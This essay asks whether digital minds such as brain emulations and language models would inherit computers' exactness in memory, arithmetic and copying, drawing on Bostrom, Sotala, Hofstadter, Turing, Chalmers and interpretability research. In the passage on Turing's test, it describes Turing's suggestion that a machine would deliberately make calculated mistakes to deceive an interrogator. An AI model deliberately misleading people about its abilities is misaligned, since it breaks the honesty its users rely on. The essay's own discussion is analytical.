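# Whether digital minds would be superhuman in memory, calculation and perfect copying

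## Digital minds, computers and what counts as superhuman

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software on a computer. It can be a software copy of a particular human brain or a system that engineers design or train without copying anybody. The term does not imply that such a mind is conscious. Many writers on the subject expect digital minds to be better than people at remembering, calculating and copying themselves, because computers are already so good at storing data, doing arithmetic and duplicating files. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints a list of ten expected advantages from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), including speed, storage capacity and "duplicability".

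### Two kinds of digital mind

The definition is nearly the same as the one in Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012), which divides digital minds into uploads and artificial general intelligences. Sotala uses "upload" to mean a mind that was originally human and now runs as a program.

The more exact term for this is brain emulation, which means making a digital mind by scanning a particular brain and simulating its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The scan would have to record the brain's cells, the connections between them and the strength of each connection. A program would then calculate how each simulated cell responds to the signals reaching it. Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ* describes the result as a simulation of a specific person, living in a virtual environment and reacting to virtual hunger and virtual weather.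 Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. Sotala cites a 2008 estimate by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that running an emulation at normal speed would most likely take between 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations per second. The range is so wide largely because nobody knows how much of the brain's fine detail a simulation has to include.

Designers who do not start from a brain can use any method that works, and Sotala remarks that the resulting mind may have little or no resemblance to the human psyche. It might also need far less computing power. The estimates that Sotala collected for this kind of mind included 10<sup>11</sup> and 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, and one author thought a computer of the time would be enough.

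Sotala was writing before language models became important. They now underlie AI assistants and agents, and are the current systems people most often mean when they talk about digital minds. People disagree about whether a given language model should be called a mind, but the discussion below does not depend on the answer.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. This kind of neural network is a long calculation done in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights or parameters, adds up the results, applies some simple further operations and passes the outcome to the next layer. Large models have many billions of weights. The weights determine what the network does, so the same program with different weights would produce different text.

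Training, rather than a programmer, sets the network's weights, which start out more or less random. The training program feeds the network a stretch of text cut into short pieces (whole words or parts of words), and the network gives a probability to every piece that might come next. The program compares those probabilities with the piece that did come next, then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that makes that piece more probable. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Developers usually add further rounds that reward useful answers or correct solutions. After that, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model.

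In use, the model produces its output one piece at a time. It calculates probabilities for the next piece from the text so far, and the surrounding software picks one and adds it to the end. The calculation then runs again on the longer text. The model uses this same process to write a poem or answer a sum. It can take only a limited amount of text into account at one time, and this limit is called the context window. A running language model draws on two stores of information: the weights, which are the same in every conversation, and the text in the window, which differs from one conversation to the next.

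### What ordinary computers do better than people

In 2025 a single server computed pi to 314 trillion decimal digits in nearly 110 days. According to Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026), its forty solid-state drives could store a total of 2.4 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), and the results took up 0.3 petabytes of that.

For comparison, Rajveer Meena recited 70,000 digits of pi from memory in Vellore, India, in March 2015. Guinness World Records reports that Meena wore a blindfold and took nearly ten hours. The server holds 314 trillion digits, about 4.5 billion times as many. Reciting them all at Meena's pace of roughly two digits a second would take some five million years.

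Stored data is of little use unless one can find things in it. A computer can go straight to the digit at a given position because every location in its storage has a numbered address. To find an item in a sorted list, it can compare the item with the middle entry, discard the half that cannot contain the item, and repeat. Searching a billion entries this way takes at most thirty comparisons. A person looking up a word in a printed dictionary does something similar, but much more slowly and with a much smaller list.

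For arithmetic, people usually quote the speed of the fastest supercomputer. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) puts LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, at 2.198 exaflops, or about 2.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second. That is just above the bottom of the range that Sandberg and Bostrom gave for emulating a brain. But these operations are not exact. TOP500 (2026), the project that ranks the machines, describes the figure as double-precision performance, meaning the machine keeps about sixteen significant digits of each number and rounds off the rest. Rounding seldom matters in engineering, but it can matter when someone needs an exact answer. For example, 99,999,999 squared is 9,999,999,800,000,001, but the standard double-precision format cannot represent that number and gives 9,999,999,800,000,000.

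Computers do exact arithmetic with whole numbers instead. Each core of an ordinary modern processor (a processor has several, working side by side) can multiply two eight-digit whole numbers exactly about once per clock tick. Recent laptop chips run at around 4.5 billion ticks a second, so each core can do about 4.5 billion of these multiplications a second. For longer numbers, software combines several steps, much as a schoolchild does in long multiplication. Yee's table of timings on *y-cruncher*, the website of the program behind the pi record, lists a sixteen-core laptop-class chip that computes a billion digits of pi in about ten seconds. Yee does not accept a record computation until a different formula has confirmed the digits.

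Aaryan Shukla, from Maharashtra in India, set six records for mental arithmetic in a single day at the age of fourteen. Guinness World Records' *‘Human Calculator Kid’ shatters six world records with incredibly speedy mental maths* (2025) lists ten multiplications of two five-digit numbers in 51.69 seconds, or 5.2 seconds each, and ten of two eight-digit numbers in 2 minutes 35.41 seconds, or 15.5 seconds each. By the school method, a five-digit multiplication involves 25 products of single digits and an eight-digit one involves 64. At Shukla's speeds, that would be between four and five single-digit products a second in both cases, plus the carrying and adding. He may well use other methods, and told Guinness World Records that it all goes by too fast to describe. In the 15.5 seconds that Shukla needs for one eight-digit multiplication, one core of the laptop chip could do about 70 billion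 of them.

Bostrom argues that such gaps exist because the brain is badly suited to long chains of steps. A nerve cell fires at most about 200 times a second, while the processors he had in mind run at about two billion cycles a second. Anything a brain does in under a second can therefore involve little more than a hundred steps in sequence. The brain compensates by doing a great many things at once, which helps much more with recognising a face than with carrying digits in addition.

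Of the three abilities, copying is the one in which people have achieved the least. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom write in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that one of the most basic features of software is how easily and quickly it can be copied exactly, provided there is hardware to run it on. The Windows version of Yee's program is a 45-megabyte file, or about 360 million bits (0s and 1s). Everyone who downloads it successfully gets the same bits in the same order.

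Computers can copy data exactly because a bit has only two permitted values. A slightly weak signal for a 1 still counts as a 1, and the machine rewrites it at full strength, so small disturbances do not build up from copy to copy as they do when someone photocopies a photocopy. A large enough disturbance can still flip a bit. To catch such errors, software calculates a short fingerprint of the original file and another of the copy, and if the two differ, it copies the file again. Much of the reliability of computers comes from checks like these rather than from flawless parts. The team behind the pi record tried three times to finish a run without interruption. Yee reports that hardware and software problems hit the first two attempts, but all three ended with the correct digits.

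People who want to copy a string of digits without writing it down have to memorise it, and some compete at doing so. In traditional contests, according to *An introduction to memory competitions, records and techniques* (2025), competitors memorise for between five and sixty minutes and then have two or three times as long to recall. Memory League, a newer digital format, allows at most one minute to memorise and four to recall, and the best players compete to memorise a fixed number of items fastest. The International Association of Memory lists Alex Mullen's Memory League record as 80 digits in 11.45 seconds. Eighty decimal digits carry about 266 bits of information. A laptop can copy a 45-megabyte file in a fraction of a second, while Mullen, at his record rate, would need about six months without a pause to memorise it and would then still have to reproduce it.

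### Superhuman compared with whom?

On figures like these it seems obvious that a computer is superhuman at all three tasks. Yet the word has no definite meaning until one says which humans are on the other side. Here it means better than humans at a stated task, and always with the comparison named. The comparison may be with a typical person, with the best person, with a person who has a computer, or with a group of people. One multiplication is enough to show how much turns on the choice:

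73,914,682 × 58,260,397 = 4,306,298,717,448,754

A typical person cannot do this multiplication in their head. The school method requires 64 single-digit products and many intermediate sums, while human working memory, by Bostrom's figure, holds only four or five items. With pencil and paper, the same person would probably need several minutes and might well make a mistake. A phone's calculator gives the answer at once, so compared with a typical person it is superhuman by any standard.

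The phone still wins if the comparison is with the best person. Guinness World Records suggests that Shukla could probably do mental arithmetic faster than a reader could type it into a calculator, but that is unlikely for this problem. It takes eighteen keystrokes, counting the multiplication and equals signs, so anyone who types more than about 1.2 a second will beat Shukla's average of 15.5 seconds. Multiplying two five-digit numbers takes twelve keystrokes, which must fit into 5.2 seconds. Many people can comfortably type at that pace, but it leaves less room for mistakes. Addition reverses the result. Shukla added a hundred four-digit numbers in 30.9 seconds, and entering them on a calculator in that time would take 500 keystrokes at sixteen a second, which is faster than anyone can type. If the numbers are already in a spreadsheet, however, the computer finishes before Shukla has read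 the first one. The result therefore depends on when timing starts, even for the same task and the same person.

A phone is better at multiplication than any unaided person, but this advantage disappears if the person has a phone too. A digital mind that answers this multiplication correctly in a second could therefore be superhuman compared with Shukla but ordinary compared with an accountant who has a calculator.

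Groups are harder to place. Eight people with pencils could each multiply the first number by one digit of the second, and then someone could add up the eight results. They would be faster than most individuals but slower than the phone. They could also do the calculation twice and compare answers, which would make the group more accurate than its members as well as faster. A thousand people can do a thousand separate multiplications at once, and before electronic machines, observatories and armies employed rooms full of people for such work. The most demanding comparison is with a large organisation whose members all have computers. It is also the realistic comparison for most important work, since engineers and scientists do not normally work alone and without equipment.

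As with arithmetic, how far a digital mind surpasses people in storage depends largely on whether they have computers. Someone with a laptop and an internet connection can look up more text than any memory champion ever learned, so a digital mind with a great deal of stored text may be far ahead of an unaided person but roughly level with an equipped one. Equipment also makes a large difference in copying documents, since a person with a laptop can duplicate a file exactly as well as the laptop can. But no equipment lets people duplicate themselves. They have children instead, and as Sotala points out, a child takes nine months to gestate and then close to two or even three decades before it can do productive work.

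### Three claims that are easy to run together

"Computers have perfect memories, so a digital mind would be superhuman" contains three separate claims that need different kinds of evidence.

One claim is that chips and drives can store, calculate and copy in the ways described above. This is a claim about the substrate, the physical machinery that a mind runs on. Engineers can test it by timing calculations and comparing checksums of copies, and nobody seriously doubts it for ordinary computers.

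Another claim is about the mind that runs on the machine. Suppose a digital mind is running on the server that stores the 314 trillion digits of pi, and someone asks it for the digit in the five-billionth place. The digit is on the drives, but the mind may not be able to produce it. A test would ask the mind for the digit and check its answer, after specifying whether it may use only what it can recall, or also written notes or a separate program that reads the file. This report uses "inheritance" for the step from "the substrate can do this" to "the mind running on it can do this".

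A still stronger claim is that a mind with one or more of these abilities would be superhuman in general, not only at reciting digits or multiplying. Testing this would require specifying which people to compare the mind with, then comparing them on a wide range of tasks, many of which have little to do with storage or arithmetic.

All three can appear within a few lines, even in careful writing. In the passage on storage in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom begins with hardware and warns against measuring human working memory and a computer's memory chips on the same scale. In the same sentence, he says "it is clear" that the hardware advantages will make it possible for digital minds to have larger working memories, which is a claim about the mind. He is less confident in the next sentence, where he says this "might" let such minds intuitively grasp certain complex relationships that people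 can only work through by laborious calculation. That claim is about understanding rather than memory.

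## The argument that a digital mind inherits the computer's abilities

Bostrom is not the only writer to go so quickly from chips to minds. With every step in place, the argument runs as follows:

1. Computers are far better than people at retrieving stored data, at calculating and at copying.
2. A digital mind runs on a computer.
3. Whatever runs on a computer has the computer's abilities, or engineers can cheaply give it those abilities.
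4. Therefore a digital mind that equals people in everything else is superhuman, because it has these three abilities as well.

The first premise is true if computers are compared with people who have no equipment, and the second is true by definition. Premise 3, the inheritance premise, is two claims joined by "or". One is that a mind acquires the machine's abilities just by running on it. The other is a prediction about engineering and its costs, which could be true of one kind of digital mind and false of another. People can easily accept the argument because of the first claim and then defend it with the second.

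### Who has argued it

In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), the inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote that once computers reach a level of intelligence comparable to ours, they "will necessarily soar past it". His reason was that machines will be able to share what they learn with billions of other machines at once. A person who learns French cannot download it to somebody else, because the learning consists of intricate patterns of connections and chemical concentrations among brain cells.

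"Necessarily" is a strong word for this. Kurzweil also expected engineers to get the software for intelligence by copying the human brain. Bostrom includes memory sharing among his ten advantages, but he says that the first brain emulations could not swap memories because they would lack a common format for them.

Luke Muehlhauser's *Plenty of Room Above Us* (2011) points out how far machines have surpassed us at arithmetic, and says there is no reason in principle why they could not surpass us by a similar margin at designing technology or at general reasoning. This may well be right about what is possible. But engineers built those machines to do arithmetic, so their lead tells us little about how well a machine built to reason would add.

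The two best-known catalogues of advantages are more careful. Sotala sorts the advantages of digital minds into four categories:

- Hardware advantages are more processing power, greater speed and more capacity to do things in parallel. Sotala works out that a mind only 10% faster than its rivals would gain more than an extra month in a year.
- Self-improvement advantages come from changing the mind itself, by giving it better algorithms, new specialised parts or different motivations.
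- Co-operative advantages include copying, easier communication and the transfer of skills from one mind to another.
- Human handicaps are the biases and faulty shortcuts in our own reasoning, which a digital mind might lack or might be able to remove.

Bostrom's list, as AI Impacts reprints it, has five advantages in hardware and five in software. The hardware advantages are the speed of the computing elements, the speed of communication between them, their number, storage capacity, and a mixed group that includes reliability and lifespan. The software advantages are editability, duplicability, coordination of goals, memory sharing, and new modules and algorithms. Exact arithmetic is not a separate item in either catalogue, though it is the ability people most readily associate with computers. Bostrom comes closest when he remarks that many mental tasks would be much more efficient if fast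 step-by-step processing complemented the brain's talent for recognising patterns and was "integrated with" it. Somebody would have to do that integrating, so the remark supports the part of premise 3 about engineering but doesn't address the part about automatic inheritance.

A more recent statement is *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It says the laws of physics permit geniuses that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, never sleep, copy themselves and trade experiences. Like Bostrom's, the speed estimate is based on how much faster transistors switch than nerve cells fire. Even if it took a thousand transistor operations in a row to do the work of one nerve impulse, the digital version would be about 10,000 times faster. The supplement also says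 computers generally calculate much faster than people soon after somebody works out how to make them do the right sort of computation at all, citing the pocket calculator as an example. That condition matters a great deal. A calculator multiplies quickly because its designers knew exactly what multiplication is and built circuits for it, but no comparable specification exists for most of what a mind does.

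The philosopher John Danaher comes closest to stating the bare inference. In a 2013 article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he asked whether there is good reason to expect artificial minds to have decisive advantages over us. He answered "Superficially, yes", because computers are already faster and more efficient in some respects and would need only to acquire the other competences that make up general intelligence. The article is mainly a summary of Sotala, who suggests that extra parallel hardware might provide something like a larger working memory. Danaher credits artificial minds with an advantage over us in both memory capacity and "fidelity of recall". Accurate recall seems to be his own addition, and it is an easy assumption to make without noticing when the subject is a computer. He thought the case needed more work, but he questioned only whether the advantages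 were of the right kind to produce runaway self-improvement or a catastrophe, not whether artificial minds would have them.

### Hofstadter's objection

Douglas Hofstadter had questioned this more than thirty years earlier in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about minds, mathematics and machines. He asks whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast, and his answer, which he presents as speculation, is "Perhaps not".

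Hofstadter reasons from the human case. A brain's cells perform elaborate calculations, but nobody can load the prices on a grocery bill into their neurons and read off the total. He distinguishes the level of the neurons from what he calls the symbol level, where a person's concepts and thoughts are. We operate at the symbol level and have no access to the neurons that do our thinking, and Hofstadter sees no reason why an intelligent program should have such access to its own hardware. He even thinks access would be harmful, because a mind that could put numbers into the circuits it was thinking with would scramble its own thoughts.

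Hofstadter also expects that a program that understood numbers as we do would add about as slowly as we do. An adding circuit represents the number 2 as a pair of bits, but a mind associates it with dots on dominoes, the idea of evenness, words such as "couple", and much else. The program would have to handle all these associations while adding.

Human vision, an example from Bostrom's own list, offers some support. Working out a three-dimensional scene from the flat patterns of light on two retinas takes an enormous amount of computation. The brain does this constantly and without apparent effort, yet a person may struggle with a textbook geometry problem. Whatever geometry the visual system carries out, the person can't use the results to solve such problems.

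The automatic half of premise 3 rests on the fallacy of composition, the assumption that what is true of the parts must be true of the whole. Ordinary software is full of counterexamples. A chess program may share a disk with an encyclopedia and still be unable to name the capital of Peru, because nobody wrote instructions for it to open the encyclopedia. If a programmer simulates an old mechanical adding machine, including a worn gear that sometimes fails to carry, the simulated machine will sometimes give wrong totals even though the processor executes every instruction correctly.

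Reasoning from parts to whole is sometimes valid. If every step of a program takes half the time, the whole program takes half the time. Speed therefore passes from a machine to a mind running on it, provided the mind's work does not have to wait for something outside the machine. Ease of copying passes too, in the sense that anyone with access to the mind's files can copy them. Accuracy at sums and the ability to find a fact on a disk are different because they depend on how the parts are organised, so each of the computer's abilities has to be examined separately.

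Hofstadter's "Perhaps not" is a modest answer. His argument shows only that a thinking computer need not add fast, and leaves open whether engineers could make one that did. Hofstadter himself allows that they could give it a pocket calculator. On access to one's own mental processes, Muehlhauser's *Plenty of Room Above Us* takes the opposite view. It lists such access as an advantage machines will have over us and says that some programs already have it, giving the example of Eurisko, a program from around 1980 that could rewrite its own rules of thumb.

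The two views conflict less than they seem to, because "access" can mean either permission to read and change the files that store a mind or the ability to use the underlying computer in thinking. A digital mind might well have the permission. Eurisko could use it because its rules were statements in a programming language, each with a recognisable job. A brain emulation that opened its own files would find an immense table of connection strengths, and a language model would find billions of weights. Reading those numbers is not the same as thinking with them, just as a neuroscientist does not remember more by studying a scan of her own brain. Hofstadter denies that a mind can use its own substrate as a calculator merely by being made of it, and permission to read a file does not change that.

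### Turing's wrong sum

The idea that a thinking machine would naturally be good at arithmetic is as old as the modern debate. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and receives the answer 105621 after a pause of about thirty seconds.

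The correct sum is 105721. The answer has a 6 in the hundreds place instead of a 7, a very human mistake that comes from forgetting to carry. In the tens column, 5, 6 and the 1 carried from the units make 12, so 1 carries into the hundreds. Adding it to 9 and 7 makes 17, but leaving it out makes 16.

Turing does not comment on the error. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* says a mathematician of his ability is unlikely to have left it there by accident, and interprets it as a joke for alert readers. Turing does admit elsewhere in the paper that he often calculates "in a hurried, slipshod fashion", which is slight evidence that the error was accidental. But a later passage makes it more probable that the error was deliberate. Turing considers the objection that an interrogator could unmask the machine by its "deadly accuracy" in arithmetic, and replies that a machine programmed for the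 game would deliberately make mistakes calculated to confuse the interrogator.

On this view the thirty-second pause is also an act, because Turing assumed that the machine could have given the correct sum at once and would have to slow down to pass for human. He relied on the same assumption when he remarked that slow and inaccurate arithmetic would immediately give away a man pretending to be a machine. Hofstadter's thinking computer, by contrast, might need the thirty seconds to work out the sum.

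Turing acknowledges that a machine can work exactly as designed and still give wrong answers. He distinguishes "errors of functioning", in which a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine depart from its design, from "errors of conclusion", in which it produces a false statement. A machine with no faults could type "0 = 1" repeatedly. His more realistic example is a machine that draws general conclusions from particular observations, which must sometimes be wrong even if its circuits work perfectly.

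Towards the end of the paper, Turing proposes building a simple "child machine" and teaching it, since writing an adult mind by hand would take far too long. He expects human fallibility to appear in such a machine without special coaching, because learnt processes never give complete certainty of result. (The printed text says that the fallibility will be "omitted", but the reason that follows makes sense only if he expected it to appear.) Turing notices the tension with what he said earlier and leaves readers to reconcile the two passages. One way is to read them as describing different machines. A machine whose programmers wrote its rules for addition would have to fake its mistakes, while one that learnt to add from a teacher might make genuine ones. Language models are much closer to the taught machine, since nobody writes the rules of arithmetic into them.

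### The accountant on a perfect chip

Brain emulation is the clearest test of the inheritance premise's claim that a digital mind gets the computer's abilities automatically, because the definition of an emulation specifies what the mind must be like. Suppose engineers scan the brain of an accountant who is quite good at mental arithmetic but makes occasional slips. They run the emulation at normal speed on a computer whose chips never get a multiplication wrong, and somebody asks the emulated accountant to multiply 47 by 86 without paper.

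The accountant multiplies 47 by 86 using the method taught in school. Six times 7 is 42, so the last digit is 2 and the 4 is carried. Six times 4 is 24, and adding the 4 makes 28, which gives 282. Next, eight times 7 is 56, so the 5 is carried. Eight times 4 is 32, and adding the 5 should make 37, for a second line of 3,760 and a total of 4,042. But the accountant is also trying to remember the 282 and forgets to add the 5, so the second line becomes 3,260 and the answer 3,542.

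When somebody asks the emulation the same question, the spoken or written words reach the simulated brain as signals in simulated sensory nerves. The chip's instructions are for simulating cells. For each cell, the program multiplies every incoming signal by the strength of its connection, adds up the results and works out whether the cell fires. The chip gets every one of these products right, such as 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.28, but it never receives an instruction to multiply 47 by 86.

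None of these products represents 47 or 86. In the accountant's head, thinking of 47 is a pattern of activity spread over many cells, and the emulation reproduces that pattern as many separate numbers, each describing a cell or a connection. The pattern then develops as it would have in the living brain. The emulation recalls that eight sevens are 56, holds the 5 for a moment, forgets it, and answers 3,542. In Turing's terms, the machine has made an error of conclusion but no error of functioning.

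Whether an emulation of an accountant would make the same mistake as the accountant on the same question depends on how faithful the emulation is and how much chance there is in the firing of nerve cells. It is safer to predict that the emulation would make about as many mistakes as the accountant, and of the same kinds. A better chip would not prevent them, because computing every product to more digits would only simulate the accountant's brain more exactly, including its tendency to forget carries.

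Emulating a brain is a very wasteful way to do arithmetic. At the lower of the Sandberg and Bostrom estimates, it takes 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second. If the accountant needs ten seconds for the sum, the computer performs 10<sup>19</sup> operations and gets the wrong answer to a problem that one core could have solved with one multiplication. In Hofstadter's later dialogue *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test* (1981), a philosophy student called Sandy makes a similar point by imagining a program that calculates as a schoolchild does. It would sometimes get careless, scrawl its answers illegibly and doodle in the margin, and it would be no more reliable than a shop assistant adding up a bill by hand. Sandy thinks the program would still be worth writing because we would learn from it about schoolchildren and shop assistants.

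Running the emulation faster would give it an advantage over the original accountant. At the 10,000-fold speed-up in the Yudkowsky and Soares supplement, the ten-second sum takes a thousandth of a second. The emulated accountant could do it five times, keep the most common answer and still finish long before a person with a calculator had pressed the first key. This would remove many careless slips, but not a mistake that the accountant makes every time, such as a misremembered multiplication table. The emulation still wouldn't have the chip's own arithmetic, since one core could do about 4.5 million multiplications in that thousandth of a second, all of them correct. The emulation could also practise. Ten years of training would take less than nine hours at that speed and might make it as good at mental arithmetic as Aaryan Shukla, but it would still do sums in the human way.

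For the emulation to multiply as the chip does, the engineers would have to add something, most simply a calculator on the simulated desk. The accountant would type in the numbers and read the display, as accountants do now, and the engineers would not need to change the simulated brain.

A direct connection would be far harder. One component would have to detect, from the activity of the simulated cells, that the accountant was thinking of 47 and 86 and wanted their product, then convert the two numbers to binary and pass them to the chip's multiplication circuit. Another would have to convert the result into the pattern of activity that means 4,042 in this particular brain, and produce it where the accountant would take it for the answer. Building these components requires knowing how the accountant's brain represents numbers, whereas one can make the emulation by copying the cells and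 connections without understanding what any of them contribute.

Memory and stamina work the same way. On the server used for the pi record, the emulation would still know only the digits of pi that the accountant had learned, perhaps five or six. Bostrom counts it as an advantage of machines that brains tire after a few hours of work and microprocessors do not. The processor would run as fast in the evening as in the morning, but the emulated accountant would still get tired, because the program simulates a brain that tires. Sotala reports that Carl Shulman has suggested replacing the tired emulation with a copy saved when it was rested, or editing out the effects of fatigue on the simulated cells. Both remedies would probably be worth having, but neither comes automatically with the hardware.

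### Three routes to inheritance

The accountant example shows that running on a computer is not enough to give a mind the computer's abilities, so the half of premise 3 about automatic inheritance is false as a general rule. A particular digital mind might still have a particular ability for some other reason, and there are three ways this could happen.

An ability is native if the mind's own processing produces it. The emulated accountant is natively as good at arithmetic as the original accountant. A language model's native ability is less obvious because there is no human original to compare it with. Training might produce an exact procedure for long multiplication, or a rough one that works for small numbers and fails for large ones, and the hardware does not determine which. Researchers can find out by giving the model arithmetic problems with no outside help and counting its mistakes,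 or by looking inside the network for the procedure it uses.

The mind may instead use a tool, as the accountant uses the calculator on the desk. The tool is a separate program that does the work and returns a result. This takes far fewer resources than the other routes, so it is the best defence of the word "cheaply" in premise 3. People can use tools too. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, mentions the possibility of surrounding a brain with ever more sophisticated technology until the combination, an "extended mind", far exceeds the brain alone. He counts such combinations as artificial and compares them with people as they are now.

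The remaining route is redesign, in which engineers, or the mind itself, change how the mind works to give it a new ability. The direct connection to the chip's multiplication circuit would be one example, and Bostrom's new modules would be another. He observes that people find seeing, hearing music and using language easy because the brain seems to have dedicated machinery for each, and suggests that an artificial mind could have equally specialised machinery for engineering, computer programming or business strategy.

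Sotala describes a proposal by Yudkowsky for a "codic cortex", a part of the mind that would perceive computer code as our visual system perceives objects. We see a blue cup as blue in both yellow and red light, although the light reaching the eye is quite different. Similarly, a program that lists the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, each the sum of the two before it) is commonly written either with a loop that repeats a step or with a function that calls itself. The two versions look very different, but a mind with a codic cortex would see at a glance that they do the same thing. Such a module would go well beyond anything computers already do, so there is no existing tool from which a digital mind could borrow the ability.

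There is no sharp line between redesign and tool use. If the accountant's link to the multiplication circuit were fast and required no conscious effort, people would disagree about whether the accountant had become good at multiplication or just had a very convenient calculator. For most purposes it is more useful to ask what the mind has to do for itself. With a calculator on the desk, the accountant must recognise that the problem calls for multiplication, type the right numbers and notice if the answer looks absurd. A deeper redesign might automate some of that work.

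### Which minds can be improved

Redesign works only if somebody can change the mind without ruining it. According to Sotala, hardware advantages require hardware to keep improving, copying requires enough machines to run the copies, and nearly all the other advantages "rely on minds being sufficiently modifiable". Sotala's examples of advantages that depend on modifiability to some degree include the benefits of extra parallel power, freedom from bias, new mental modules, better communication and the transfer of skills.

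Minds may not be easy to modify. Sotala cites an argument by the AI researcher Richard Loosemore that a mind's overall behaviour may not follow in any traceable way from the local behaviour of its elements. An engineer who adjusted the elements would then have no theory for predicting the effect. It is also unclear whether general intelligence rests on a compact set of principles, as relativity does, or on a large collection of special tricks. If it rests on tricks, understanding one may help little with understanding the next.

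Designers could plan a new mind to be easy to understand, and even let it read its own design documents. An emulation, however, would have whatever organisation the original brain had. Sotala describes a way of changing an emulation without understanding how it works: make thousands of copies, change each in a different way, test them for a long time and delete those in which the change did harm or made no difference. Whether or not it is acceptable to treat a copied person this way, the process would be slow, and some harmful effects might appear only after the tests had ended.

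Chalmers argues from the methods people might use to build a mind. He calls a system AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. A method of building AI is extendible if people can easily improve it to yield more intelligent systems. He argues that if AI arrives at all, an extendible method will produce it or will soon follow from the method that did. People will then be able to extend that method, and the result will be AI+.

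Not every method of creating human-level intelligence can be extended to create greater intelligence. Chalmers notes that biological reproduction is the standard method, but getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation is not obviously extendible either, because beyond a certain point a better emulation is only a closer likeness of the brain. Chalmers thinks emulation could still speed up progress, because emulated researchers could run on fast hardware or work in large clusters, and because studying and modifying emulated brains might reveal how to improve them. But he thinks emulation must be combined with another method to lead to AI+, or artificial intelligence above the human level. Faster hardware alone would not be enough, since he treats speed and intelligence as separate.

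Chalmers is more optimistic about the other methods of building a mind. Programmers can nearly always improve a program, so a directly programmed mind would probably not stay at the human level for long. If a mind came from machine learning, its makers could improve the learning algorithm or continue the training. He says the same of artificial evolution, in which a computer generates many variants of a program and keeps the best. An opponent could reply that human intelligence is at or near some limit, or that we happen to be unable to build minds above our own level. Chalmers finds neither idea very plausible, though he does not claim to have ruled them out.

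This is a better argument for superhuman minds than the one from inheritance, and it does not use premise 3. It would work just as well if computers were poor at arithmetic, as long as people could keep improving the minds that ran on them. It therefore does not establish whether those minds would have exact memories or do sums reliably. Chalmers suggests that intelligence, depending on how it is measured, might correlate closely with an ability such as calculation and less closely with wisdom. He adds that abilities that correlate in people need not correlate in artificial systems. A method that makes each new mind better at science than the last might therefore leave its skill at long multiplication almost unchanged.

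## Arithmetic done inside a trained network

The emulated accountant gets sums wrong because the original accountant does, but a language model isn't a copy of a person. Without a calculator or room to write anything down, it can only use whatever procedure training left in its weights.

Many large models use only some of their weights, called the active weights, for any one piece of text. To produce a single piece of text, a chip running a network with 100 billion active weights performs about one multiplication and one addition for each, or roughly 200 billion operations. The chip carries out every operation as specified, but the text may still give the wrong answer to 347 × 682 (the correct answer is 236,654).

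Working the problem by hand shows where the difficulty lies. Multiplying each digit of one number by each digit of the other gives nine small products. These fall into columns by place value, and each column also receives a carry from the column on its right.

| Column | Products of digits | Sum | Sum plus carry | Digit written | Carry passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7×2 | 14 | 14 | 4 | 1 |
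| Tens | 7×8 + 4×2 | 64 | 65 | 5 | 6 |
| Hundreds | 7×6 + 4×8 + 3×2 | 80 | 86 | 6 | 8 |
| Thousands | 4×6 + 3×8 | 48 | 56 | 6 | 5 |
| Ten thousands | 3×6 | 18 | 23 | 3 | 2 |
| Hundred thousands | none | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The digits at the two ends are the easiest. The final 4 depends only on 7 × 2, and rounding the problem to 350 × 680 gives 238,000, which is close enough to get the first two digits. The middle digits depend on most of the digits in both numbers. The 6 in the thousands column requires two products and a carry of 8 from the hundreds column, which in turn depends on carries from the tens and units columns. A language model also writes its answer from left to right, so it has to account for the carries before it has written any of the digits they come from.

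A person multiplying two three-digit numbers works through the columns one at a time. A network can calculate all nine digit products at once, because each layer does many operations in parallel. But each layer can use only the results of earlier layers, so the number of layers limits how many steps can depend on one another in a single pass, however many weights the network has. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) formally defines this limit as the length of the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps. For a calculation that needs a longer chain of steps, the model has to write out its working.

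This limit matters most for long calculations. The chain of carries in 347 × 682 is short compared with the dozens of layers in a large model, so the model should have enough layers to complete it. Getting the right answer then depends on whether the model learned a working procedure during training.

### How networks represent numbers

To find out how a language model adds, researchers record the numbers that pass between its layers, look for patterns, and then change some of those numbers to see whether the answer changes as they expect.

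Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), studied three mid-sized models and found that each represents numbers along a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. A number's position along the helix gives its size, while its angle around the helix repeats at regular intervals. If one turn covers ten numbers, then 7, 17 and 27 lie directly above one another, and the angle alone gives the last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add two numbers by combining their positions on the helix, using what the paper calls the "Clock" algorithm. On a clock face with ten hours, moving eight hours forward from 7 leads to 5, the last digit of 15. The helix is also involved in multiplication, though the evidence for its role is strongest for addition and subtraction.

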